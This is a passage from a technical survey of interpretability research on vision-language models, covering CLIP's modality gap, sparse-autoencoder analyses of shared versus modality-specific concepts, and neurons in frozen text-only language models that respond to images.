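CLIP places image and caption embeddings in completely separate regions of their shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately for 5,000 pairs from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions. The two averages were 0.82 apart, while two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. Models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences had similar gaps.

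CLIP can still match pairs correctly because its contrastive loss only ever compares images with captions, never images with images. Suppose every embedding is a content part plus an offset along one direction $u$, at right angles to all content:

$$x_i = a\,u + c_i, \qquad y_j = -a\,u + d_j.$$

The similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is then $x_i \cdot y_j = c_i \cdot d_j - a^2$. The offset lowers every image-caption similarity by the same amount, so the ranking of captions stays the same. In the loss, the factor $e^{-a^2/\tau}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. (Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that divides the similarities before the exponential. A low temperature exaggerates small differences.)

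A gap of 0.82 corresponds to $a = 0.41$ and $a^2 = 0.17$. If a horse photograph and its caption have identical content, their similarity is $1 - 2a^2 = 0.66$. If the content of a teapot caption has a cosine of 0.5 with the photograph's, its similarity to the photograph is only 0.5 × 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.25, so CLIP matches the photograph to the horse caption by a wide margin. But a second photograph whose content has a cosine of 0.9 with the first's has a similarity to it of 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.17 = 0.92. The first photograph is therefore closer to the second than to its own caption, and CLIP's training does not penalise this.

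Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random weights at the start of training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone; in an untrained ResNet, two embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders start with different cones, and contrastive training keeps them apart. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the suspected causes in a simulation and still found a gap at the end of training, so they proposed the name "contrastive gap".

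Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) ran a cleaner test in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They trained two encoders with the same architecture and starting weights on handwritten digits, showing each encoder a different random distortion of the same digit. The two sets of embeddings overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01 they separated almost immediately, even though there was only one modality and the encoders started out identical. The separation depends on a low temperature, and CLIP's temperature falls from 0.07 to about 0.01 during training. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with some mismatched pairs from within a single modality, the gap between image and text embeddings shrank and classification improved.

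This is good evidence that the loss alone can produce a gap, but other causes may add to it in practice. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists mismatched pairs, insufficient training and biased information in the data among the proposed causes.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, report that shifting the embeddings so that the image and text means match leaves the two distributions clearly separate and makes retrieval worse. If the gap were only a constant offset at right angles to the content, this shift would remove it without harming retrieval, so the modalities must also differ in some other way.

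### Latents that fire for only one modality

To look at individual concepts, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four models: CLIP, its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which is autoregressive. Each SAE learned one dictionary for images and captions together, from 600,000 MS-COCO embeddings. For each latent they computed a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

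$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]},$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's strength. A latent that fires equally for both scores 0.5. In all four models the scores piled up near 0 and 1, and almost all of the total activation belonged to latents that fired for practically one modality only.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested the latents' directions by projecting all the embeddings onto each one and checking how well the result separated images from text. For many latents, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, the accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. These directions are nearly at right angles to the axis that separates the modalities, even though the latents fire for only one of them. The firing patterns alone therefore don't establish that CLIP has one horse feature for pictures and another for words.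 The strongest latents were more often good predictors of modality.

They propose that this happens because their SAEs keep only the strongest latents and set all others to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that captions about giraffes score 0.50 along a giraffe direction, photographs of giraffes score 0.44, and everything else scores about 0.1. If a latent needs a score of 0.47 to be kept, it fires for the captions but not for the photographs. The concept then appears to be text-only, even though the photographs' embeddings contain nearly as much of the giraffe direction as the captions' embeddings do.

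Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore also score pairs of latents. Their BridgeScore multiplies how strongly two latents fire together on matched images and captions by the cosine between their directions:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(D_i \cdot D_j),$$

with $D_i$ for the direction of latent $i$. If an image latent and a text latent for giraffes have an average product of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.6, the pair scores 0.18. Two latents that always fire together but are at right angles score zero. The scores reveal many-to-many links between related image and text latents. They are a way to find candidates, and do not show that the model relies on any particular pair.

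The share of single-modality latents also depends on how they are defined. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, trained an ordinary SAE on CLIP's MS-COCO embeddings and found that 5,364 of its 8,192 latents fired for both modalities. They counted a latent as shared if it fired for at least one image and at least one caption among 10,000 pairs, which may help explain why their result looks like the opposite of the earlier one. A latent that fires equally strongly for 999 captions and one image would count as shared but have a modality score of 0.001.

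Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, applied a similar score to the coordinates of CLIP's embedding instead of SAE latents. Their Modality Dominance Score for coordinate $d$ is the image's share of the absolute activation, averaged over more than 10,000 pairs:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|x_i^{(d)}|}{|x_i^{(d)}| + |y_i^{(d)}|}.$$

Coordinates more than one standard deviation above the mean count as image-dominant, those more than one below as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal. Deleting the 426 image-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%. For text, deleting the 554 text-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 68.3%, while deleting random ones lowered it to 69.3%. As expected, deleting the dominant coordinates reduced accuracy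 more than deleting random ones, but only by one percentage point or less.

These classes are weak evidence about shared concepts. Yan and colleagues describe the cross-modal coordinates as the majority, but their deletion test has only 44. The class boundaries are relative to the average, so a model would have "text-dominant" coordinates even if every coordinate leaned towards images. The coordinates are also as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, because rotating both encoders' outputs together would change every score without changing any similarity.

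### Measuring the angle between the two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested the same-direction claim more directly. They write an image embedding $x$ and the embedding $y$ of its caption as

$$x = \Phi z = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \Psi z = \sum_i z_i \psi_i.$$

The picture and the caption have the same concept strengths $z$, but concept $i$ has a direction $\phi_i$ for images and a direction $\psi_i$ for text, both of length 1. The same-direction claim is that $\phi_i = \psi_i$ for every concept. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier methods for aligning SAE latents assumed this without testing it.

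Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, each with 8,192 latents, of which 8 could be active at a time. They used the image SAE's decoder directions as estimates of the $\phi_i$ and the text SAE's as estimates of the $\psi_i$. The two SAEs don't list their latents in the same order, so they matched latents by coactivation, running paired images and captions through the SAEs and computing the correlation between every image latent and every text latent. For each pair of latents, they then computed the cosine distance between the directions, $1 - \cos(\phi_i, \psi_j)$, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

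They did this on MS-COCO for CLIP, SigLIP2 and two other models of the same type, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP. In all four, more highly correlated pairs of latents had closer directions. But even among pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more, the distances centred on a value clearly above zero. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, for instance, image latent 1789 and text latent 1654 both respond to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. For a pair that responds to policemen, the distance is 0.50.

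A distance of 0.42 means a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 54.5 degrees. In a space of 512 dimensions, the size of a standard CLIP embedding, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. The two baseball directions are therefore far from identical, but much more similar than two random directions would be.

The exact distances are uncertain because two latents can fire for the same image-caption pairs without having the same meaning. For example, an image latent for baseball diamonds and a text latent for "batter" would correlate strongly, because photographs of baseball diamonds tend to have captions about batters, but their directions could differ simply because the concepts do. Latents that fire rarely can also correlate by coincidence, and 8,192 latents on each side give 67 million possible pairs.

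SAE directions also vary from one training run to the next. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random seeds, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.16. For the 512 most active latents, which accounted for about 99% of all activation, the average was 0.92. So for a common concept, retraining alone might produce a distance of about 0.08, well below 0.42. For a rare concept, two SAEs trained on identical data can learn very different directions. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings, but it suggests the finding is more secure for common concepts than for rare ones.

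Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, because if $\Phi = \Psi$, then $x = y$, and every caption has the same embedding as its picture. But a constant offset between images and text, counted as a concept that is always on, would satisfy the theorem even if concepts like baseball had the same direction in both. The measured distances are better evidence. Each of the two SAEs has its own bias term, which can absorb the average of its modality, so the distances probably don't just reflect the modality gap.

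Lee and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that frequency may be one cause. In their model, a concept contributes to the similarity of matched pairs in proportion to how often and how strongly it is active. Training would then align common concepts more closely than rare ones.

### Why reconstruction alone produces two latents

An SAE trained on images and text together will tend to divide such a concept in two, even if its directions are close. Take the baseball pair and choose axes so that the image direction is $\phi = (1, 0)$ and the text direction is $\psi = (0.58, 0.81)$. With one latent for each, the SAE reconstructs both exactly. With a single latent for both, the best choice is the direction midway between them, $(0.89, 0.46)$, which is about 27 degrees from each. It captures

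$$\cos^2(27.3^\circ) = \frac{1 + 0.58}{2} = 0.79$$

of each vector's squared length and loses the other 21%.

Sparsity does not favour a shared latent over separate image and text latents, since an image or a caption about baseball needs only one active latent either way. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, for an SAE with at least two latents per concept, giving each image direction and each text direction its own latent minimises the reconstruction loss to leading order as concepts become very sparse.

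With fewer latents, some latents have to represent several directions, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) groups those directions roughly by angle, not by meaning. If the image directions for horses and donkeys are 40 degrees apart, and the image and text directions for horses are 54 degrees apart, merging the two image directions adds less reconstruction error than merging the two horse directions.

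The same argument holds for losses much smaller than 21%. At a distance of 0.02, a shared latent would lose only 1%, but an SAE with spare latents would still lose slightly less by using two. Finding separate image and text latents is therefore weak evidence about how far apart the directions are.

### Dictionaries that encourage sharing

Kaushik and colleagues showed that one can rewrite a split dictionary as a shared one without losing accuracy. In the baseball example,

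$$\psi = 0.58\,\phi + 0.81\,r,$$

where $r = (0, 1)$ is a new direction at right angles to $\phi$. The picture activates the latent for $\phi$ with strength 1. The caption activates the same latent with strength 0.58 and a second latent, for $r$, with strength 0.81. Both reconstructions are still exact, and the picture and the caption now have a latent in common.

Their theorem applies this step to every pair in a dataset. If the two embeddings in each of $n$ matched pairs have a similarity above some positive number, and a split dictionary of $p$ latents reconstructs all the embeddings with non-negative strengths, then there is a dictionary of $p + n$ latents in which every picture shares a latent with its caption. Each embedding needs at most one more active latent than it did in the split dictionary. The construction may add a latent for every pair, so it does not show that a compact shared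 dictionary exists.

To find one in practice, Kaushik and colleagues add a penalty to the SAE's training:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{(z_i^{\text{image}})^2 + (z_i^{\text{text}})^2}.$$

When a picture and its caption each activate one latent with strength 1, the sum is 2 if the latents are different and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if they are the same. Training also blocks the same random set of latents for both members of a pair, so both must use the remaining ones.

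They measured alignment by zero-shot classification, which assigns a picture to the class whose caption is most similar to it. They computed similarity from the SAE's latent strengths instead of CLIP's embeddings. With a completely split dictionary, every similarity would be zero and the task would be impossible. On ImageNet, an ordinary SAE on CLIP reached 30.3% accuracy and the full method reached 37.3%. CLIP's embeddings reach 68.6%, so even the improved dictionary loses much of what CLIP uses to match pictures with words.

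The method also improved most results on CLAP, a model that does for sound and text what CLIP does for images and text. In one demonstration, Kaushik and colleagues increased the value of a latent labelled "violin" in the code for the search phrase "A peaceful song". The top search result changed from a recording without violin to one with violin as the main instrument. Editing the text's code thus had the intended effect on the audio retrieved, although this is a single example.

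Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same average squared activation in each, which they call Iso-Energy. They train a sparse autoencoder with a small penalty that raises the cosine similarity between the codes of matched images and captions, then examine which latents explain the alignment. In six CLIP-type models, the penalty raised the ratio of alignment explained by shared latents to alignment explained by single-modality latents. The ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.2 in the smaller CLIP and grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4 in the other five models. Without the penalty, it was already above 1 in four of the six.

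They then deleted all the single-modality latents. Retrieval recall changed by about 0.02 or less in five of the models, but fell by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP. The deletion nearly closed the modality gap, which shifting the means had not done. A few of the deleted latents were very strong and behaved like a constant label for "image" or "text". Others represented features found in only one modality, such as badly cropped edges in photographs.

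Lee and colleagues object that both methods put the picture's concept and the caption's concept on one latent, which loses information if the directions differ. They instead keep the image and text SAEs separate, then renumber the text latents to maximize the total correlation between latents with the same number. They compared the methods on CLIP, using the same total number of parameters for each.

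| Method | Reconstruction error, MS-COCO | Correct caption ranked first, MS-COCO | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| With Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| With Kaushik and colleagues' penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The objection about lost information applies to Kaushik and colleagues' penalty, which raised the reconstruction error by about a sixth but still gave the best accuracy on ImageNet. The other penalty hardly affected reconstruction, so lost information cannot explain why it didn't improve alignment in this test, which used a different kind of SAE from the one Dhimoïla and colleagues had used.

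The effect of that penalty also depends on its weight. In Lee and colleagues' analysis of a single concept, merging the baseball pair becomes worthwhile only when the weight exceeds $2(1 - 0.58)/(1 + 0.58) = 0.53$. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001. The two versions of the penalty are on somewhat different scales, but a weight that small should not be able to merge directions 54 degrees apart. It more likely selects among dictionaries that reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well, some with many more shared latents than others.

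The separate SAEs also did well in a test that supports matching latents by correlation. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues found the text latent most specific to captions that mention the object, then added the direction of the matching image latent to the embeddings of pictures without the object. The pictures nearest to the edited embeddings contained the object more reliably with separate SAEs than with either penalty.

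### How much of the split comes from the SAE

Some of the apparent separation between image and text concepts clearly comes from the method. The cut-off can hide a concept that is present in both modalities, and reconstruction favours two latents over one even when the directions differ only slightly. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the methods on artificial embeddings with known concepts. When the shared concepts had exactly the same direction in both modalities, an ordinary SAE recovered their pattern of use with a matching accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for an SAE with the penalty. When the directions differed, both versions scored about 0.82, so the penalty did not create false shared concepts.

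In Lee and colleagues' artificial data, by contrast, one SAE for both modalities worked better than two when the directions were identical. The experiments used different kinds of SAE and different mixtures of concepts, and it remains unclear how often an ordinary SAE splits a direction that the two modalities share.

The SAE is unlikely to explain the whole difference between image and text directions, though. When each modality has its own SAE, no dictionary can split a concept into an image latent and a text latent, but the matched directions still differ. For common concepts, they seem to differ by much more than retraining would produce.

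Since $\psi = 0.58\,\phi + 0.81\,r$, the same embeddings can be described as two different directions or as one shared direction plus a remainder, $r$. The two accounts differ in whether $r$ varies by concept. If $r$ is nearly the same for baseball, horses and teapots, it is a general marker of text, and each concept has one direction. If every concept has its own $r$, CLIP represents the concept itself differently in words and in pictures. The few strong, constant latents that Dhimoïla and colleagues found favour the first account. The distances Lee and colleagues measured favour the second, because the text SAE's bias should absorb most of a component that all captions share. Comparing $r$ across many concepts would test this more directly than counting shared latents.

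The remainder affects CLIP's own output less than the angle suggests. CLIP scores a picture against a caption with a dot product, to which the baseball parts of the two embeddings contribute 0.58 times the product of their strengths. The part of the caption along $r$ adds nothing to this contribution because it is at right angles to the picture's baseball direction. That would explain why deleting single-modality latents has so little effect on retrieval in most of the models. A language model that receives image vectors is less restricted, because its layers can use any direction in them, including those that don't affect CLIP's caption scores.

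## A text-only language model that is given images

CLIP's two encoders learn from pictures and captions together, so neither modality comes first. A frozen language model is a clearer case of a new modality, because any feature in it that responds to a picture was learned from text. In the strictest experiments, the vision encoder was trained without text, and a single linear map is its only connection to the language model.

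### Frozen models from 2021 onwards

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, froze the attention layers and MLPs of the language model GPT-2. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, and small sets of parameters for position and for rescaling activations. On one image task, the trained parameters made up 0.086% of the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the frozen GPT-2 reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the same network with its layers frozen at random starting weights. A larger frozen GPT-2 reached 72.1%, slightly more than a small transformer trained in full. Lu and colleagues took these results as evidence that language training produces computations that work in any modality.

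The comparison with full training was wrong. Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate (the step size of training) for nearly all tasks. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, tuned it separately for each variant, and full training then reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10, against 66.3% for the frozen model. The frozen text-trained model still beat frozen random weights on all four tasks they tested. So training on text leaves something useful for images, but a random network with trained input and output layers achieves most of the same accuracy. The output is also a class number, so the experiment doesn't test whether a picture of a horse activates anything connected with the word "horse".

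In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) had the model answer in words. They trained a vision encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images, passing the training signal back through a frozen language model of 7 billion parameters. The encoder turned each picture into two vectors. The system answered 29.5% of questions in a standard visual test correctly, and 38.2% after four worked examples. A blind version, trained the same way on blacked-out pictures, scored 26.2% and 33.3%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from guessing plausible answers, and the picture added three to five points.

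The evidence on factual knowledge is more relevant to reuse. The captions had general words like "person" in place of names, so any name in an answer had to come from the text training. In a hand-picked example, the system linked a photograph of an aeroplane to the Wright brothers. On questions that need outside knowledge, it scored 5.9% with the 7-billion-parameter language model, 4.0% with a much smaller one, and 3.3% without seeing the images. These scores are low, but they suggest that a picture can prompt the model to use facts it learned from text. However, the encoder was trained only on gradients passed back through the language model, so it could learn to produce whatever vectors worked.

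In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze the vision encoder as well as the language model. Their method, LiMBeR, trains only a single linear layer between the encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They compared encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. BEIT was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels or text, while NF-ResNet-50 was trained to sort images into named classes. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which rewards informative words that also appear in human captions.

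| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score, MS-COCO | Captions that name the animal shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | class names | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | none | 4.8 | 0.4% |

When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was often a similar one. The most common wrong animal shared, on average, 62% of its listed properties (such as stripes or claws) with the right one, about the same as with the other encoders. But BEIT's vectors did not help GPT-J answer questions. Given four examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% correctly with the picture and 37.0% without it. When Merullo and colleagues used a BEIT that had also been fine-tuned on class labels, the caption score rose to 51.0, so the labels seem to matter more than the architecture.

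The approach now works at a much larger scale. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that a frozen text-only model of 743 billion parameters, with about 50 million adapter parameters added, scored 71.4% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. Two unrelated language models gave nearly the same results. Models of every size failed to compare one image with another, a task the training data did not include. Language models can compare two things described in text, so a model that can recognise things in pictures cannot automatically apply its other text skills to them.

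### Tracing a caption back to neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues examine the internals of the BEIT version of LiMBeR. They compare it to Molyneux's question, which asks whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. They also describe its captions as on par with those from CLIP, but the scores, 22.3 for BEIT and 54.9 for CLIP, do not support this.

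BEIT divides a picture into 196 patches and gives each a vector of 1,024 numbers. The linear map, which has about 4.2 million weights, turns each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as GPT-J's word embeddings. GPT-J receives the 196 vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the sentence.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the map already translates each patch into a word. They found the five word embeddings nearest to each mapped patch and measured how well they fitted the picture using CLIPScore, which is based on CLIP's similarity between an image and a text. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human captions. For a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest tokens included "nav", "GY" and "done". They concluded that the translation happens inside GPT-J. The test only rules out that the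 mapped vectors lie close to the right word embeddings, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* has since used another method to read an adapter's output from the first layers.

To find the neurons responsible, they scored each one by its activation times a gradient:

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}.$$

Here $c$ is the first noun in the caption, $y_c$ is its logit, and $Z_k$ is the input to neuron $k$'s activation function at one image patch. The derivative is the rate at which the logit changes as $Z_k$ increases. If $Z_k$ is 2 and the derivative is 0.01, the score is 0.02, an estimate of how far the logit would fall if $Z_k$ were zero. The estimate assumes that the logit changes along a straight line between the two values:

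$$y_c(Z_k) - y_c(0) \approx Z_k \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the score for every neuron. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each of its 28 layers, so removing them one at a time would take 458,752 runs. However, the score can be far off when a neuron's effect is nonlinear or when other neurons would compensate for its removal.

In the seven sample images in the study's supplemental material, the top neuron's score ranges from 0.004 to 0.021. Even the largest score would change the odds of the word by only about 2% at that patch, so the word in the caption must depend on many neurons together.

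A second calculation shows which words a neuron promotes. An active neuron adds its output weight vector $w_k$, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Applying the logit lens to $w_k$ instead of to an activation gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. For unit 2019 in layer 14, the top words include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden", and the unit is active on patches that show horses. On their project page, Schwettmann and colleagues describe a unit in layer 12 that promotes "swimming", "fishes" and "water" and is most active on the parts of images that contain water.

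Only half of the high-scoring neurons were interpretable, meaning that at least seven of their top ten tokens were English words of three letters or more. Some of the others seem unrelated to any particular subject. One unit in layer 9, whose top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements", is among the top 20 for five of the seven sample images. The score evidently also picks up neurons that help with captions in general.

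Most of the top-scoring neurons lie in layers 5 to 10. To test whether their words fit the pictures, the study again used CLIPScore:

| Text compared with the image | CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| Words from neurons of a different image | 21.74 |
| Words from the image's own top neurons | 23.43 |
| GPT-J's caption | 23.62 |
| Nouns from human captions | 27.89 |

The neurons' words score close to GPT-J's captions, but this comparison makes them look better than they are. It uses the best-scoring neuron for each image but only one caption, and many of the captions are poor. Comparing them with the mismatched neurons' words is more informative. The difference there is 1.69, which is modest given that human nouns score 6.15 higher than the mismatched words.

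The neurons are also active where the object appears in the image. Schwettmann and colleagues mapped each neuron's activations over the image patches, kept the strongest part of the map, and compared it with human outlines of the objects. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. In all 12 categories, the high-scoring neurons overlapped the outlines more than random neurons from the same layers did. In one example, unit 2019 alone had an overlap of 0.36, and the average map of the top neurons had an overlap of 0.68. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, the neurons chosen for a class were on average more active for new images of that class than for images of the other classes.

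### Removing the neurons

Schwettmann and colleagues removed the top-scoring neurons for each image, up to 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total. This lowered the probability of the original noun by 80% on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

The captions often shifted to a related subject before becoming incoherent. With 50 neurons removed, "a man surfing on a wave" became a man in a kayak on a lake. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a lioness" with 400 removed and "a tiger" with 3,200 removed. Other changes were less orderly. "A man and his horse" became "the soldiers on the road" with only 100 removed, and a caption about a cake with writing on it ended as "the day".

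This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for the caption. But they were chosen for each image using a score that estimates the effect of removing them, so removing random neurons was bound to do less damage. A stricter control would have removed the top neurons for a different picture. If removing the top neurons for a picture of a dog damages a caption about a bridge just as much, those neurons are necessary for captions in general, and there is little evidence that they represent dogs.

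### The missing test on text

The scores, maps, ImageNet test and ablations all use pictures as input, so none of them measures the same neurons on text. The study never reports, for example, what unit 2019 does when GPT-J processes a sentence about horses. "Multimodal" also means something different here than in the work on CLIP. As *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) notes, Schwettmann and colleagues chose the term because the neurons translate visual information into text.

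Because the language model is frozen, the unit's output weights come entirely from training on text. Whenever the unit is active, whether on a sentence or a photograph, it adds a multiple of the same vector and directly promotes the same words. Sharing on the output side therefore follows from how the system was built.

The words decoded from unit 2019 don't show that it detects mentions of horses in text. During text training, the unit was presumably active in places where words about horses were likely to come next. Such places include the word "horse" itself and the phrase "she saddled the", where the horse hasn't been mentioned yet. A unit that responds only to the second kind predicts the word without detecting it, and would produce the same decoded words. The linear map could also have found combinations of numbers that activate the unit in a way no sentence does, because its training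 rewarded any output that led to the right caption. The map's small size and the neurons' selectivity on new images make this less likely but don't rule it out. Running GPT-J on ordinary text and sorting the sentences by the unit's activation could settle the matter.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, made a similar measurement in another system, LLaVA 1.5. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through it and recorded all 352,256 MLP neurons on both the visual and the text tokens. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples that activated it most strongly and counted how often it was clearly active on several visual tokens, several text tokens, or both. They assigned a neuron to a class if more than 80% of its examples showed the same pattern.

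By this standard, 5.5% of neurons were multimodal, 5.4% responded only to visual tokens, 14.2% only to text, and 5.7% to neither. The remaining 69% or so did not fit clearly into any class. One multimodal neuron was active on the doughnuts in a photograph and on the tokens for "doughnuts" in the description. In most of the cases Xu and colleagues looked at, the neuron responded to the same subject in both the image and the text, but the 5.5% includes all neurons active on both kinds of token, even if the subjects differ.

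The experiment is limited as evidence of reuse for two reasons. LLaVA's developers had fine-tuned the language model on images, so a doughnut neuron may have changed or appeared during that training. The descriptions also came after the picture in the same input, so attention could have carried information from the visual tokens to the word. Running the descriptions without the picture through the original text-only model would avoid both problems. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* compares a text model with the vision-language model built on it, neuron by neuron, but it focuses on neurons that are consistently active during reasoning tasks, which need not represent any particular object.

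### Three methods that find different neurons

In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) searched for multimodal neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, a similar system, using a score that needs no gradient. They multiplied each neuron's activation at the last position before the model produces a noun by how strongly the neuron's output weights promote that noun. The top-scoring neurons were mostly in the higher layers. For a picture of a church, these neurons decoded to "church", "Kirche" and "religious", while those selected by the gradient score decoded to fragments like "dex" and "igung".

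Much of the advantage that Pan and colleagues report is built into the score. A neuron can rank highly for "church" only if its output weights promote "church", so we should expect it to decode to that word. The score applies at the text position just before the word appears, so it probably finds neurons that would help produce "church" in any sentence.

Their interventions are more informative. Adding noise to the output weights of just five neurons removed a noun from the caption or turned the caption into gibberish, while adding noise to five random neurons did nothing. They also edited the output weights of top neurons to promote a different word. After an edit from "bird" to "cat" based on one image, LLaVA described a bird in another photograph as a cat, but its caption for a river without birds did not change. The edit acts between recognizing the animal and producing the word, so the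 model may still have represented the animal as a bird.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, started from the picture instead, digitally erasing an object, such as a bear, and filling in the background. They kept the neurons whose activation at the image positions was much higher with the bear than without it, then used a gradient filter to discard those that did not affect the word. They compared the three methods in MiniGPT-4 by adding noise to the selected neurons at the image positions, using three images for each of 30 kinds of object.

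| Method | Layers of the selected neurons | Target object missing from captions | Other objects still named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | mostly early | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Pan and colleagues | mostly the last | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Sato and Takagi | middle to late | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The first row provides some of the control that the original ablation lacked. Adding noise to the neurons that the gradient score selected for one object also removed most other objects from captions. In one case it reduced a caption about a bear to a long run of the letter R. With Sato and Takagi's selection, the caption instead described a large, dark-haired man standing on the same rocks. The models differ, and strong noise is harsher than removal, so this does not overturn the GPT-J result, but it does suggest that many of the 6,400 neurons removed there were not specific to the object.

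The second row is less fair because Sato and Takagi applied at the image positions a score that Pan and colleagues designed for the last position. A last-layer neuron's output at an image position cannot reach the caption, because no later layer can carry it to another position. Adding noise there was therefore bound to have little effect.

Sato and Takagi's own method compares a picture with a nearly identical one, which excludes neurons that respond to images in general. However, they set its thresholds by hand for each image and used only cases in which erasing the object also removed it from the caption.

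The studies disagree about layers mostly because their methods measure different things. Measuring effects that start at the image patches and pass through the rest of the network favours early neurons, while measuring direct effects on the next word favours late ones. The figure of layers 5 to 10 therefore does not show that GPT-J turns pictures into words there. All three studies measured neurons only while the model was processing a picture.

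### Why one linear map can be enough

Merullo and colleagues interpret the success of the linear map as evidence that vision models and language models organise concepts in a similar way. The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the encoder represents a patch as a sum of concept directions $a_i$ with strengths $z_i$, and the language model produces the right words if it receives the same strengths along its own directions $b_i$. A linear map $P$ with $P a_i = b_i$ for every concept then does the whole job:

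$$P\Big(\sum_i z_i a_i\Big) = \sum_i z_i \, P a_i = \sum_i z_i b_i.$$

If none of the $a_i$ is a linear combination of the others, such a map exists for any choice of $b_i$. The directions for "horse" and "donkey" could be 26 degrees apart in the encoder and 90 degrees apart in the language model, and one linear map could still send each to its counterpart. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the map can place up to 1,024 directions freely. The arrangements of directions in the two models have to match to some extent only when there are more concepts than that.

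A working map therefore mainly shows that the encoder has a consistent direction for each concept and that the frozen language model can use the mapped input. The map does need such an encoder, since random encoders failed almost completely. What the encoder represents also explains much of BEIT's weakness. Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders and found that BEIT usually encodes fine categories less well than the other two, so some animal names were missing because BEIT had not encoded the information needed to produce them.

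*Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024) supports the same division of labour. When researchers adapt a system to a specialised kind of image and keep the language model frozen, the projection learns to use knowledge already in the language model rather than extract the specialised attributes itself.

### Whether vision and language models converge

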